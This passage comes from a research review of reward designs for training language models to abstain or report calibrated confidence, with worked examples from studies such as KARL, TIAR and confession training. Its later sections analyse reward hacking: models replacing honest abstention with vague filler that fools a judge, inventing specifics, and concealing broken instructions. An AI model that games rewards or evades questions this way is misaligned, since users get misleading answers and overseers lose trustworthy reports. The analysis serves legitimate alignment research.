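| Llama 3.1 8B, full KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-way reward | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

Most of Llama's gain came from adding the first stage. Using the binary reward for the whole first stage made the model stop abstaining altogether, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

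KARL also produced more wrong answers than the three-way reward. Its total score is higher for Llama only if each wrong answer deducts less than 1.5 points, and for Qwen only if it deducts less than about 0.75. KARL produces more wrong answers partly because it treats a question as answerable if even one attempt succeeds, which can happen by luck. If a model has a 10% chance of being right and attempts a question eight times, there is a 57% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Whenever that happens, KARL penalizes abstention as severely as a wrong answer, which encourages guessing.

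*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the proportion of right answers instead. It keeps the three-way reward but adds 1 − 2p̂ to the abstention's advantage, where p̂ is the share of the group's attempted answers that were right. In the earlier group with one right and two wrong ages, p̂ is 1/3, so the abstention's advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.63. If all attempts are right, the adjustment is −1.

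If all attempts are wrong, the adjustment is +1, so TIAR strengthens the signal that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. Pan and colleagues did not report a collapse, but they trained for only 20 updates on 656 questions derived from CRAG, where the three-way reward had already worked well.

TIAR's measured benefit was too small to show that it improves on the plain three-way reward. It beat that reward on 17 of 31 test sets at deciding when to abstain, and on 11 of 24 for accuracy. The abstract reports the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but the results section reports them in only one for Llama and two for Qwen. All results come from single training runs, and an adjustment at 30% strength did much worse than either no adjustment or the full amount.

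### Rewarding a stated confidence

Che and colleagues propose removing "I don't know" from training. The model must answer every question and report how likely its answer is to be right. After training, a program compares this confidence with a threshold and shows the user the answer if the confidence is high enough, or an abstention if it isn't.

The usual way to score the report is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence, c, and the outcome, y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2026) subtracts it from a reward for being right:

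reward = y − (c − y)²

Suppose a model answers "16" and would be right on 60% of questions like this one.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The honest report earns the most, and false confidence loses more points than slight modesty. The reward for being right is also necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, whereas the honest 60% report would lose 0.24 points on average. Che and colleagues show that the reward for accuracy should have more weight than the Brier score. With equal weights, a model that is always wrong and says so has almost no incentive to start improving.

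The researchers gave accuracy double weight in their experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share of answers above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. These results support the method, but a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, and the researchers did not test confidence that the model states in words.

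Mohamadi and colleagues compared their method, Reinforced Hesitation, with one that asked the model to state its confidence in words. On competition mathematics, the two did equally well when mistakes carried no penalty, and Reinforced Hesitation did better at every other penalty level. The model was already right on nearly 90% of the problems, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is safer when most answers would be wrong.

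Mandatory answering can discourage evasion. Filler counts as a failed answer, and the program writes the abstention, so the model has no reason to learn a vague substitute. But this depends on the grader. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can check, because a judge that sometimes gives credit for hedged text would distort the confidence scores too. A single confidence score is also hard to interpret for a long reply that mixes certain statements with guesses.

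### How filler could replace "I don't know"

These experiments mostly used short answers and an easily recognized form of abstention. In open dialogue, a model can instead write a vague paragraph, and the reward depends on how the judge classifies that paragraph.

Suppose a model has learned to abstain on a difficult question. It writes eight replies, seven of which say "I don't know" and one of which is filler. With the three-way reward, the advantages are:

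| How the judge classifies the filler | Filler's advantage | Each abstention's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −2.65 | +0.38 |

If the judge accepts filler 5% of the time and otherwise treats it as an abstention, all the learning from these groups favors filler, because only the judge's mistakes make the replies' scores differ. A rare grading error could therefore teach a model to replace honest abstentions with evasion if training runs long enough and the penalty for departing from the original model is weak.

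Treating filler as wrong prevents this as long as the judge catches more than half of it. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because dividing rewards by their standard deviation cancels it out. Che and colleagues found the same effect for wrong answers. When at most one reply in a group attempts an answer, a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the confidence threshold for answering falls from 90% to 50%.

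Some versions of the training method subtract the average without dividing, as Mohamadi and colleagues' did on the puzzles. A heavier penalty then works as intended. If the judge accepts a share m of evasive replies as right, and the others lose e points, evasion earns

m − e × (1 − m)

on average. Honest abstention earns more when e is above m / (1 − m). A judge that accepts 20% of evasive replies needs a penalty above 0.25, and one that accepts 60% needs a penalty above 1.5.

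Penalizing evasion can create false confidence if the judge confuses honest doubt with evasion, as Eva-4B, the earnings-call detector, often did. "Probably 16, but I'm not certain" would then score lower than "It is 16", and the model would learn to stop expressing doubt. A training judge therefore needs to be tested on correct but hedged answers as well as on filler.

These are calculations, not observations. None of the abstention studies above counted evasive replies separately, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would start to evade.

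### Signals for open dialogue

Four existing ideas might provide a better reward, though their developers designed most of them for other problems.

The most direct way to train against evasion is to gate the reward on whether the response contains the requested information. Yu and colleagues trained models with such a gate, but did not isolate its effect or measure how often the trained models left out a final answer. A gate alone encourages guessing, so the reward also needs to penalize wrong answers and score abstention separately.

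Rewards for individual claims suit longer replies. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen et al., 2025) reports that rewarding only factual precision led models to write less detailed and less relevant replies. This is close to evasion, and it arose unintentionally in real training. The researchers then rewarded precision, relevance and the amount of correct detail together. The trained model's hallucination rate was on average 23.1 percentage points lower across six tests, and its replies contained 23% more detail.

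The scores measured detail and relevance rather than whether each reply contained the requested information, so a model could still earn points for true details about the wrong part of the topic. Checking claims against a list of what the user asked for would make this harder, but someone has to write the list, and a model could invent plausible information for the items it was missing if the checker didn't catch it.

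Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs of vague and specific replies to address the preference for generalities. They measured vagueness in the reward models' choices, not in the replies of a chatbot trained with them. The obvious way to exploit such a reward is to invent specifics, since a claim like "Austria set the age at 18 in 1994" sounds more specific than a paragraph about democracy.

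In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025), a version of GPT-5 replied and then wrote a "confession" describing which instructions it should have followed and whether it had done so. A judge rewarded the confession only for honesty, and this reward did not affect the one for the original reply, so the model could admit a fault without being penalized for it.

In tests designed to provoke misbehavior such as reward hacking and ignoring instructions, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. The tests did not focus on polite non-answers. Confessions might work well for evasion, because "I did not give the price" is easy to check against the reply. But the user still receives the evasive reply unless the system acts on the confession. If the developer starts deducting points when the model confesses to a fault, training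 again rewards hiding it. A model could also confess to faults it didn't commit, so the judge has to penalize false admissions.

A developer could combine the gate with claim-level scoring by grading each piece of requested information separately. For illustration, a right answer could score 1 point, an admitted gap 0, a concealed gap −0.5 and a wrong answer −1. Suppose dogs are allowed on the night train and a ticket costs €29.

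| Reply | Are dogs allowed? | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, and a ticket costs €29." | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Yes, but I don't know the price." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes, and a ticket costs €15." | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Yes. Bring a leash and a muzzle." | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Traveling with a dog takes some planning." | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

This reward favors a partial answer that admits what is missing over an answer that invents the price or one that leaves information out without saying so. A model could try to exploit it by adding "I don't know the rest" to every reply, so the judge should accept an admission only if it names the missing information.

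Nobody appears to have tested this combination. A useful experiment would train copies of the same model on open questions, with and without the penalty for concealed gaps, and have people classify samples of the replies from before and after training. It would need to count right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and evasions separately, because a fall in any one of the last three could mean that replies had shifted to another.
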